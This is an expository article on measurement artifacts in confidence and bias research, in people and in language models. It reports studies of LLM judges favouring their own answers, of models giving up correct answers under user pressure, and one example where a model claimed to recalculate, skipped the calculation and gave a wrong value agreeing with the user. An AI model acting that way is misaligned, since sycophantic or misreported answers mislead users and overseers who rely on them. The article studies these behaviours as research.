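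Kumar and colleagues found this problem in an image classifier whose confidence they had already adjusted. With 15 groups, its calibration error seemed to be about 2 points, but finer groups showed that the true figure was at least twice as high. They had 25,000 images, so they could use many groups without much bias. Most tests of language models are smaller. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with the best number of groups, the bound on the total bias falls only as the inverse cube root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

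A model can also be calibrated and still be unhelpful. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, users can't use its confidence to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), distinguishes this model from a more informative one. This model scores 0.21, where lower is better. A model that states 90% for half its answers and 50% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, has the same accuracy and calibration error but scores 0.17.

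### Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data

By the early 1990s, psychologists had two apparently contradictory findings about human confidence. Some started with an event's true probability, compared it with people's average estimate, and found underconfidence. Others started with people's stated confidence, measured how often they were right, and found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They showed that random error in people's judgments was enough to produce both.

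Suppose someone answers equal numbers of hard, medium and easy questions, with a 60% chance of being right on the hard ones, 75% on the medium ones and 90% on the easy ones. Two-thirds of the time they state the correct chance, and otherwise they state one of the other two at random. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 75%, but when the answers are grouped, confidence is higher than accuracy in some groups and lower in others.

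| Answers in the group | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence of 90% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Stated confidence of 60% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Easy questions | 82.5% | 90% |
| Hard questions | 67.5% | 60% |

An analyst would find overconfidence by looking only at the answers given with 90% confidence, and underconfidence by looking only at the easy questions.

More data would not remove these gaps, so a person who hears "90%" should expect the answer to be right only 82.5% of the time. But the gaps come from random errors in the stated confidence, not from a general tendency to be too sure. In a review of the research, Harvey (1997) objected that psychologists who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word differently from those who first tried to explain it. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy over all the answers is a better test for a general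 tendency, because random errors mostly cancel out unless the ends of the scale cut them off.

### Hard tests and trick questions

Psychologists have often found that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the *hard-easy effect*. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argued that most of this effect is an artifact. One reason is that analysts use accuracy to measure difficulty and also subtract it from confidence to calculate overconfidence, so luck affects both measures. If four people all have 75% confidence and a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, two might score 80% by luck and seem underconfident by 5 points, while the other two score 70% and seem overconfident by 5 points.

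Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect should appear. If *d* is the accuracy on a test and *f* is the average confidence, overconfidence is *f* − *d*, and its covariance with accuracy is:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

This is negative whenever accuracy varies more than confidence from test to test. Accuracy nearly always varies more, even for someone perfectly calibrated on every question, because it also reflects the luck of getting each question right or wrong. Merkle concludes that the presence of the effect cannot be used to tell good judges from bad ones.

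If the tests are long, the size of the slope between overconfidence and accuracy can still be evidence of miscalibration. Suppose the true difficulty of a set of tests varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, and average accuracy is 75%. On tests of 50 questions, a perfectly calibrated person's apparent overconfidence would fall by about 0.14 points for every extra point of accuracy. On tests of 1,000 questions, it would fall by less than 0.01 points. A much steeper slope would need another explanation.

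Juslin and colleagues found a slope of −0.63 in experiments from their own laboratory. After they corrected for luck in the scores and for errors near the ends of the confidence scale, the slope was −0.20. They describe the effect as nearly eliminated, but the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so a considerable effect could remain.

They also found, across 130 results from studies of general knowledge, that overconfidence depends on how the questions are picked. Average confidence was 73% both when researchers chose the questions and when they drew them at random from a defined set, such as all large German cities. Accuracy was 64% on the chosen questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1, probably because people who write quizzes favor surprising facts. Harvey's earlier review, however, reported that some overconfidence remained even after researchers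 had dealt with this problem.

Question selection has a stronger effect on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which also reports calibration error. The exam excluded questions that the filtering models answered correctly, but this did not lower their confidence in their wrong answers. Those models would therefore have looked badly overconfident on the exam even if they had been well calibrated on all the questions that experts submitted.

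### The Dunning–Kruger plot

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on tests of humor, grammar and logic greatly overrated themselves. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice their mistakes. The usual evidence for this *Dunning–Kruger effect* is a plot that groups people by test score and shows each group's average self-rating.

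Random numbers produce much of the same plot. If 1,000 imaginary people have random scores and random self-ratings, both as percentiles, the bottom quarter averages about the 12th percentile in score, because the analyst selected it by score, and about the 50th in self-rating. It seems to overrate itself by 37 or 38 points, and the top quarter seems to underrate itself by the same amount. If scores and self-ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the bottom quarter's average self-rating is still about the 39th percentile. If everyone also rates themselves 20 points too high, that average rises to about the 59th, close to the published figure.

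The people in this simulation have little or no insight into their own ability, so it shows that the plot would look much the same if low and high scorers were equally bad at judging themselves, not that low scorers judge themselves well.

Luck in the test scores explains only part of the original gap. If two versions of a test had a correlation of 0.7, people in the bottom quarter on the first would average about the 24th percentile on the second. A self-rating at the 62nd percentile would then be 38 points too high instead of 50. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) corrected for unreliable scores and found that poor performers still overrated themselves. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of people. Their data best fitted the explanation that low scorers are also worse at telling whether they have answered a question correctly. These further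 analyses provide some evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, but the plot does not.

### Are language models overconfident?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. This 9-point difference is signed, so it does not have the upward bias of expected calibration error. With about 6,300 questions, sampling error is also too small to explain it.

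But the figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science questions and on reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, but they tended to be overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. A different mix could have made the average difference larger, smaller or negative.

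The study's best evidence comes from a new test called LifeEval. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so luck doesn't affect the model's score. The researchers also set the difficulty themselves instead of inferring it from the model's results, which avoids the problem with luck that Juslin and colleagues identified.

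For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2%, but the guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the chance was 92.0%. Random error in the models' confidence could produce these figures, but the models would have to ignore the question about 44% of the time and state random confidence levels averaging 66%, which would itself be a serious fault.

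Models also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. In the table, the slope shows how much overconfidence rises as the questions get harder. A slope near 0 means confidence falls about as much as it should, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty.

| Model | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
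| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

The first three are reasoning models. On average, the five reasoning models in the study were not overconfident on LifeEval, while the six others were overconfident by about 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected calibration error was only 2.5 points. If the researchers had marked each guess as right or wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown a calibration error of about 4 points on a test of this size, so they could not have measured such a small error.

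### Do code models show a Dunning–Kruger effect?

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and concluded that they show the effect. Overconfidence was greatest in the weakest models and in the languages the models knew least, such as COBOL and Prolog. But the analysis groups results by accuracy and then measures overconfidence as confidence minus that same accuracy. A model that stated 80% confidence in every language, or stated its confidence at random, would produce the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that the effect might be purely statistical, but its main analysis has no null expectation to test this.

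One of its measures cannot show overconfidence. The models compared pairs of questions and chose the one they were more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into chess-style ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.6 on this scale does not mean a 60% chance of being right, so subtracting accuracy from it is meaningless.

The paper's main correlation, 0.775, is between accuracy and the difference between two measures of confidence, not overconfidence. It is also positive, which the paper interprets as better performers overestimating themselves more, the opposite of a Dunning–Kruger effect. The paper reports the same correlations and p-values for the six models as for the 37 languages. A p-value of about 0.00000002 is right for 37 languages, but with six models the same correlation would give about 0.07. The models may well be too confident in unfamiliar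 languages, but the study does not show that weaker models have less insight into their mistakes.

### Gaps too large for chance

In *MIRROR*, Jason Wang (2026) tested 16 models on 112 tasks that each combined two skills. Every model had average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points. With 112 tasks, the standard error of each model's accuracy is at most about 5 points, so sampling error cannot explain gaps this large in all 16 models. The gaps may be smaller on easier tasks.

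The benchmark's main calibration measure is harder to interpret because it takes an absolute gap for each task. If a task is marked right or wrong, a perfectly calibrated model with 50% confidence is always off by 50 points. The measure then subtracts the gap for one of the two skills, but this doesn't necessarily bring the result to zero, since a model may be much surer of a single skill. Wang reports values from 43 to 76 points and notes that no model's confidence interval includes zero, but this would be good evidence of miscalibration only if a calibrated model scored zero.

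Wang also reports that an outside system for routing difficult tasks away from the models cut "confident failures" from 60% to 14%. The measure counts only wrong answers that a model gave without help. Removing a random 76% of the tasks would have reduced it by the same proportion, so the result does not show that the system chose the right tasks.

A direct comparison avoids most of these problems. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured models' confidence in the same answers twice, presenting them once as the model's own and once as a user's. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answers were presented as the model's own. The answers were identical, so differences in accuracy or difficulty cannot explain the gap. The 26% is the largest effect across six models, three benchmarks and three ways of measuring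 confidence, so the typical effect is probably smaller. Presenting the model's answers as the user's improved calibration, which suggests the extra confidence was unjustified.

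## Models that favor their own answers or abandon correct ones

Some researchers report that language models favor their own answers when grading. Others report that models abandon correct answers as soon as the user objects. Both claims depend on sorting cases by the model's first answer and then looking at what it does next. But the first answer reflects how hard the question is for the model and how lucky the model was, so it would help predict the next response even if the model had neither fault. Psychologists overlooked a similar problem in a well-known experiment on choice for half a century.

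### Do people like things more after choosing them?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate the items again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this *spreading* and have usually explained it by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. On this view, people who have just rejected something feel better if they decide they never liked it much.

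Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because rankings are imprecise and a choice provides a second measurement of the same preferences. Suppose 100 people rank 15 art prints, then each chooses between the prints they ranked 7th and 9th. For 75 of them, the print ranked 7th really belongs three places above the one ranked 9th. For the other 25, it belongs one place below. Everyone chooses the print they prefer, then ranks the prints again, this time accurately. In the first group, the chosen print's lead grows from two places to three, a spread of 1. In the second, the chosen print goes from two places behind to one place ahead, a spread of 3. The average spread is 1.5 places, although no one has changed their mind.

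Adding a control group that ranks twice without choosing does not help if the groups are treated differently. Researchers often excluded people who chose their lower-ranked item, about 25% of participants. They could not exclude the same kind of people from the control group, because they did not know what its members would have chosen. In the example, the remaining choosers would have a spread of 1 and the control group a spread of 0.

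Chen and Risen found a simpler version of the error in a 2007 study of four-year-olds and monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The experimenters took three items, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally. They let the child choose between A and B, and then between the rejected item and C. Children who had rejected B chose it over C only 37% of the time, and the experimenters compared this with 50%. But if a child prefers A to B, the possible orders of preference are ABC, ACB and CAB, and C ranks above B in two of the three. A child whose preferences never changed would therefore choose B about 33% of the time.

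Chen and Risen had some participants choose after the second ranking to measure the effect of choosing. These participants' choices revealed the same preferences but could not have caused the spreading.

| Experiment | Participants | Spread, choice before second ranking | Spread, choice after second ranking | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 (−0.9 to 1.8) |
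| 2 | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 (−0.05 to 2.05) |

When the choice came too late to have any effect, the spread was still 80% as large in the first experiment and 48% as large in the second. Neither difference is statistically significant, but together the two experiments suggest that choosing added about 0.8 places to the spread, with a standard error of 0.4. This is weak evidence of a real effect, and Chen and Risen left the question open.

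Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that the theorem in Chen and Risen's critique is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. The proof assumes that the average gap between the two items stays the same from one ranking to the next, but noisy rankings should regress toward the mean. If every gap shrank to zero, and most people had chosen the higher-ranked item, the average spread would be negative. In the two experiments, however, the average gap shrank by no more than 0.1 places among people who chose last, so the assumption makes little difference to their results.

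Later research supports a real effect of choosing. Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spreading also appears when people choose blindly, so that their preferences cannot guide the choice. Johansson and colleagues (2013) found that choices can affect later preferences. They used *choice blindness*, in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the item they chose for the one they rejected. The title of another study, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), fairly describes the evidence, but the traditional measure of spreading cannot separate the effect of choosing from the preferences people already had.

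### When a model grades its own answer

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. If one of the answers is the judge's own, the simplest measure of *self-preference* is how often the judge votes for it. A strong model's answer should often win, so more careful studies count only the questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the other. Every vote for its own answer is then a mistake, and researchers have treated the share of such votes as bias.

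This share should be above zero even if models don't favor their own answers, because a model that failed a question is probably also a poor judge of answers to it. If it guesses which answer is better, it will vote for its own 50% of the time. If it failed because of a misconception, it may vote for any answer that contains the same misconception, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. For each question the judge got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and kept the rival answer the same. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" meant worse than the rival. They then calculated:

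self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. If several models had failed the same question, they averaged over those models. They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 9 datasets covering mathematics, programming, exam questions, reading, translation and other tasks. The table shows some of the results, with votes in percent.

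| Judge and task | Cases | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another model's | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 324 | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 29 | 49.7 | 40.3 | +9.4 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading | 2,341 | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 | no |
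| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | no |

In the full table, 28 of the 54 results remain significant. Chance alone would produce about three, and 21 of the 28 also pass the Holm correction for multiple tests, so some judges evidently favor their own answers. The researchers treated all comparisons as independent, although the same answer can appear in several of them, so some p-values may be too small.

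Of the 26 results that were not significant, 21 showed either no self-preference or a preference for the other model's answer. The other five do not show that the judge was fair. Qwen2.5-7B's result in mathematics just misses significance, with a p-value of 0.051, and comes from only 29 cases.

### What the 89.6% means

The best-known figure from this research, 89.6%, is defined inconsistently in the paper. In the abstract, it seems to be the share of all self-preference covered by the results that stayed significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty, and the results match this definition, at least arithmetically. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, subtracting the votes for other models' wrong answers lowers measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0%, a reduction of 63%. These reductions average 89.6% without the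 four results for news summaries and 93.5% with them.

Some judges have well over a tenth of the bias that earlier studies reported. The average is lower because it also includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge preferred the other model's answer. In the 28 significant results, the average reduction was 75%, so about a quarter of the apparent self-preference remained. That quarter is probably somewhat too high, because selecting results for their significance favors those that chance has pushed up.

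The control also depends on the two wrong answers being equally bad. For GPT-4's news summaries, the replacements came from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. A replacement could be better than GPT-4's summary and still lose to the rival summary, so the negative result may reflect the quality of the replacements rather than a bias in GPT-4 against its own summaries. For open-ended tasks, other language models judged which answer was worse, which adds another source of error.

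A judge might also favor its own answer because it agrees with the conclusion. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Across three tests, Qwen2.5-32B's self-preference stayed at about 12 points, Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4 to 13, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 13 to 8. Agreement therefore does not explain these models' self-preference. For several models with little self-preference, the measured effect changed sign, so the control is less reliable for small effects.

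With the control, reasoning before voting had an inconsistent effect on judges' fairness, although an earlier study had suggested that it makes them fairer. When the models reasoned first, Qwen2.5-14B's self-preference in mathematics rose from −3 to 18 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's on exam questions fell from 10 to −5.

### Telling a judge who wrote the answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and repeated the task 30 times. Each model then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 with their source hidden. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favored its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly.

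After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers still found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It disappeared when they excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied (on every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighboring scores). They also found no significant average effect when they kept all ten judges but let self-preference differ between them. However, self-preference varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion, so an average near zero does not rule out bias in individual models.

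The researchers then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, while the true author changed them by only 0.02. Six judges raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. In a second experiment with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

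Chae and colleagues think their blind test supports the view that much reported self-preference is an artifact. But their labels produced a real bias that differences in quality cannot explain, because the same selection received both labels. This bias fits the earlier finding that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Developers can avoid much of the bias by not telling a judge who wrote what.

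### How often would an answer change anyway?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. In a common test, researchers object to a model's answers and count how often it changes them, but some answers would change even without an objection.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a test and a 45% chance for each question in the other half. It gets 70% right on average. If it makes two independent attempts at each question, the chance that both are right is (0.95² + 0.45²)/2, or about 55%. So when its first answer is right, its second is also right 0.5525/0.70 = 79% of the time and wrong 21% of the time. A researcher who challenged only correct answers could conclude that the model gives in to pressure about a fifth of the time, even if the challenge had no effect.

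The same model would also correct 49% of its wrong first answers, which could look like an ability to find its own mistakes. Its overall accuracy would still be 70%, because as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A fall in overall accuracy is therefore better evidence that pressure does harm than a count of abandoned correct answers.

But it would be wrong to subtract 21% from every published result, because a model in a conversation can see its first answer and tends to repeat it. The fairest comparison is to replay the same conversation without the objection. Huang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, running about 760,000 replays with and without pressure. On their arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers without an objection, even on the longest problems. If they had answered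 independently each time, 27–41% of their answers would have changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% without an objection. Ignoring this baseline would make Haiku look much more sycophantic than it is but would hardly affect the results for the other three.

### Which tests asked again without pressure?

Huang and Zhang reviewed 14 earlier tests, published from 2023 to 2026. None had replayed the same conversation without the pressure, although seven had a partial substitute. The FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023) and a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) challenged models' own answers. So did two benchmarks, SycEval by Fanous and colleagues (2025) and SycoBench-600 by Debu Sinha (2026). Jiaming Qu and colleagues (2026) used simulated peers instead of a user.

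| Test | What follows the model's first answer | Comparison without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| FlipFlop | A challenge that names no other answer | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | None for this part of the study |
| SycEval | Objections of four strengths | None |
| SycoBench-600 | Doubt, an appeal to authority, or a suggested answer | None |
| Jiaming Qu and colleagues | Replies from six peers | Partial: peers who all hedge |
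| Huang and Zhang | One of nine comments from a user | The same conversation without the comment |

SycEval, SycoBench-600 and Jiaming Qu's study count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. Separate counts are better than starting only from correct answers, but without a neutral comparison they do not show how many changes the pressure caused.

In the FlipFlop experiment, models changed 46% of their answers on average when challenged. They might have changed some of those answers without the challenge, but the paper's title also reports "performance drops". Random changes between two equally accurate attempts would not lower performance, so the challenges probably did some harm, though we cannot tell how much of the 46% they caused.

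In Huang and Zhang's main test, models judged whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. The researchers then measured how much a user's comment increased the chance that a model changed its verdict. Asking "Are you sure?" increased it by less than 3 percentage points on average. The models, questions and method all differ from those FlipFlop used in 2023, so the neutral comparison alone cannot explain the contrast with FlipFlop's 46%.

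Stronger comments had larger effects. The table shows the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models. In the first three columns, the user states the opposite verdict with increasing confidence. In the last column, the user only says "I don't think your answer is right."

| Model | Hesitant opinion | Fairly confident opinion | Certain opinion | Objection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
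| GPT-5 mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 15.2 |

Sycophancy is therefore real in several recent models, even after subtracting the changes that happen without pressure. But Claude Opus 5 hardly moved, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays. Model rankings based on opinions had an average correlation of −0.01 with those based on objections, so a test with only one kind of comment cannot show which model is most sycophantic in general.

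### Wording that looks like sycophancy

A model can appear to change its verdict because of how researchers ask for its second answer. Huang and Zhang asked each model both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", in separate but otherwise identical replays. A consistent model should answer "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, models often became more likely to answer "no" to both. A test that used only one wording would count part of this shift as a change of moral verdict.

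*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem in SycEval. SycEval reports that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards (61.75% against 56.52% in mathematics). But an objection made beforehand has to name an answer, while the two weakest objections made afterwards do not. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of suggesting an answer.

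The researchers added the missing condition, an objection that names an answer and comes after the model has responded. In SycEval's procedure, naming an answer made Llama 3.1 8B 49.5 percentage points more likely to follow the user when the objection was weakest. It made little difference at the two highest strengths, where SycEval's objections already named an answer. With naming held constant, the timing effect reversed in three of the five experiments, so that models gave in less often when the objection came first.

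This is good evidence that SycEval's comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. Gupta and colleagues go further in their conclusion, saying that naming causes most of the gap SycEval reported. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of that gap each cause explains, because SycEval tested different models.

A user who names an answer can also help the model. When Qwen2.5-3B's first answer was wrong, naming the correct answer raised its share of correct final answers from 12% to 78%. When its first answer was right, naming a wrong answer raised its share of mistakes from 18.5% to 43.5%. A single figure for how often the model follows the user would combine helpful changes with harmful ones.

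### Correcting a mistake or giving in

Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions have known answers, so they show which way models change their answers under pressure. Each question describes a short program that updates two numbers many times, and asks whether one of them ends above or below a threshold.

When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed a new calculation. With most of the polite comments, 70–91% did, and between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. After a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely showed a new calculation, and it abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one example, it said it would recalculate, skipped the calculation, and gave a new wrong value that supported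 the user's answer.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with a full calculation, either correct or containing one deliberate error. When the user objected, Sonnet 4.6 corrected the flawed calculation in 57% of replies and abandoned the correct one in only 6%. When the user asked "are you sure?", the figures were 38% and 4%. The user's scripted comments were the same for both calculations, so they gave no clue about which one was wrong.

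These results bear on a dispute about *self-correction*, a model's ability to fix its own mistakes without outside help. Jie Huang and colleagues titled a 2024 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Tyen and colleagues found that same year that models seldom located errors in reasoning but could correct them once someone pointed them out. In a sample of its replies to the flawed calculations, Sonnet 4.6 identified the error or the right value at that step 39% of the time, and whenever it did, it also corrected the answer. Haiku 4.5 never did so in its sample. The conclusion that models cannot self-correct therefore no longer holds for every model, at least on this kind of arithmetic.

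### When should a model give way?

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test that challenged only correct answers, but it would ignore users who were right. Whether a model should change its answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how reliable the user is. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model is 70% sure of one, and a user who is right 80% of the time has independently reached the other. The chance that the model's answer is right falls to (0.7 × 0.2)/(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 37%, so it should switch. If it had been 95% sure, its answer would still have an 83% chance of being right, so the model should keep it.

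The question "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong. If users ask it twice as often after wrong answers as after right ones, a model's 70% confidence in its answer should fall to 54%. The model should keep its answer but has good reason to check it. Scripted tests usually include the objection after right and wrong answers alike, so it carries no information about which answers are wrong. The model has no access to this fact, and in ordinary conversations people probably object more often to mistakes.

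Some of Huang and Zhang's results fit reasonable use of evidence, since a model should give more weight to other people's opinions when it is unsure. Before applying any pressure, the researchers asked each model for its verdict on each moral story 21 times. When at least 4 of the 21 verdicts differed from the rest, a fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than when all 21 agreed.

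Other results are harder to defend. Sonnet 5 had judged all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, but it changed its verdict when a user said they were fairly confident that this was wrong. Across all the stories on which its 21 verdicts agreed, the same comment raised the chance of a changed verdict by 17.5 percentage points. GPT-5 mini yielded less to users who were certain than to those who were fairly confident, and Haiku 4.5 yielded most to hesitant users. These patterns would be reasonable only if people who sound more certain are less likely to be right.

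A fairer test would tell the model how reliable the other person is. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) did something similar by giving models advice from a fictitious adviser with a stated accuracy. Researchers can then calculate how much the advice should change a model's confidence and count only the change beyond that as sycophancy.

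## Tests against probability theory and against people

Some questions have no answer that an analyst can look up, such as how likely petrol prices are to rise or which of two jokes is funnier. Researchers can still test whether a model's answers are *coherent*, meaning that they follow the rules of probability theory or form a consistent ranking, and they can compare the answers with people's. Both methods can mislead, because random error makes answers incoherent even when the judgments behind them are sound, and people and models often take different versions of what is supposed to be the same test.

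### How noise breaks coherence

Suppose a judge compares three essays in pairs, and the essays are so close in quality that each choice is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so a cycle appears one time in four. Clear differences in quality make cycles rarer but don't rule them out. If the judge picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time, the chance of a cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 10%.

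Random error can also make probability estimates look inconsistent. "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone, and people who rate it as more likely commit the *conjunction fallacy*. Suppose a reasoner's underlying values are 30% for A and 28% for "A and B", and each stated estimate has an independent random error of about 10 points. The difference between the estimates then has an error of about 14 points, and the reasoner rates "A and B" as more likely about 44% of the time.

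Averaging 100 answers to each question would reduce the share of impossible pairs from 44% to about 8%, which is a good reason not to blame the underlying judgments. But most users ask only once, and those who base a decision on two single answers still face the 44% rate. Incoherence caused by noise is therefore a real defect in the answers, even if not in the reasoning.

### Cycles in people's preferences

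Psychologists have long debated whether people's preferences form cycles. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reconsidered Amos Tversky's famous 1969 experiment and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. The usual evidence for cyclic preferences was a cycle in majority choices, where someone usually chooses A over B, usually chooses B over C, and usually chooses C over A.

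A person whose tastes vary can produce a cyclical pattern of choices without ever having a cyclical preference. If someone holds the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, they will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A single ranking can agree with at most two of those three choices, so for any mixture of rankings the three probabilities add up to no more than 2. Regenwetter and colleagues tested such constraints and found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with preferences that never form a cycle.

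A person's choices can be consistent with such preferences even if the person doesn't have them. Someone whose preferences always form a cycle, in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time, would make each choice 50% of the time. The probabilities would add up to 1.5 and pass the test.

### Noisy memory and human probability judgments

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and psychologists have usually blamed mental shortcuts. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people follow probability theory but have noisy memories. In their model, a person recalls past episodes and counts the ones in which an event occurred, but misreads each episode with a small probability *d*. If the true share is *P*, the average estimate is:

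(1 − 2d)P + d

With *d* at 10%, a true 30% becomes 34% on average, and a true 90% becomes 82%. The errors are random, but they pull estimates toward 50%, because when an event is rare, a person has more chances to wrongly remember it happening than to forget it. Averaging many estimates would not remove this pull.

To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of estimates in which the pull should cancel. Probability theory requires that:

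P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Two of the terms are added and two are subtracted, so the four distortions should cancel. In two experiments, the formula's result averaged close to zero when applied to people's estimates, even though the separate estimates were biased. Costello and Watts argue that if people were using mental shortcuts, there would be no reason to expect the distortions to cancel so closely.

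This is good evidence that the same distortion affects all four estimates, but it doesn't show that the distortion is noise, because a person who answered 50% to every question would also score exactly zero.

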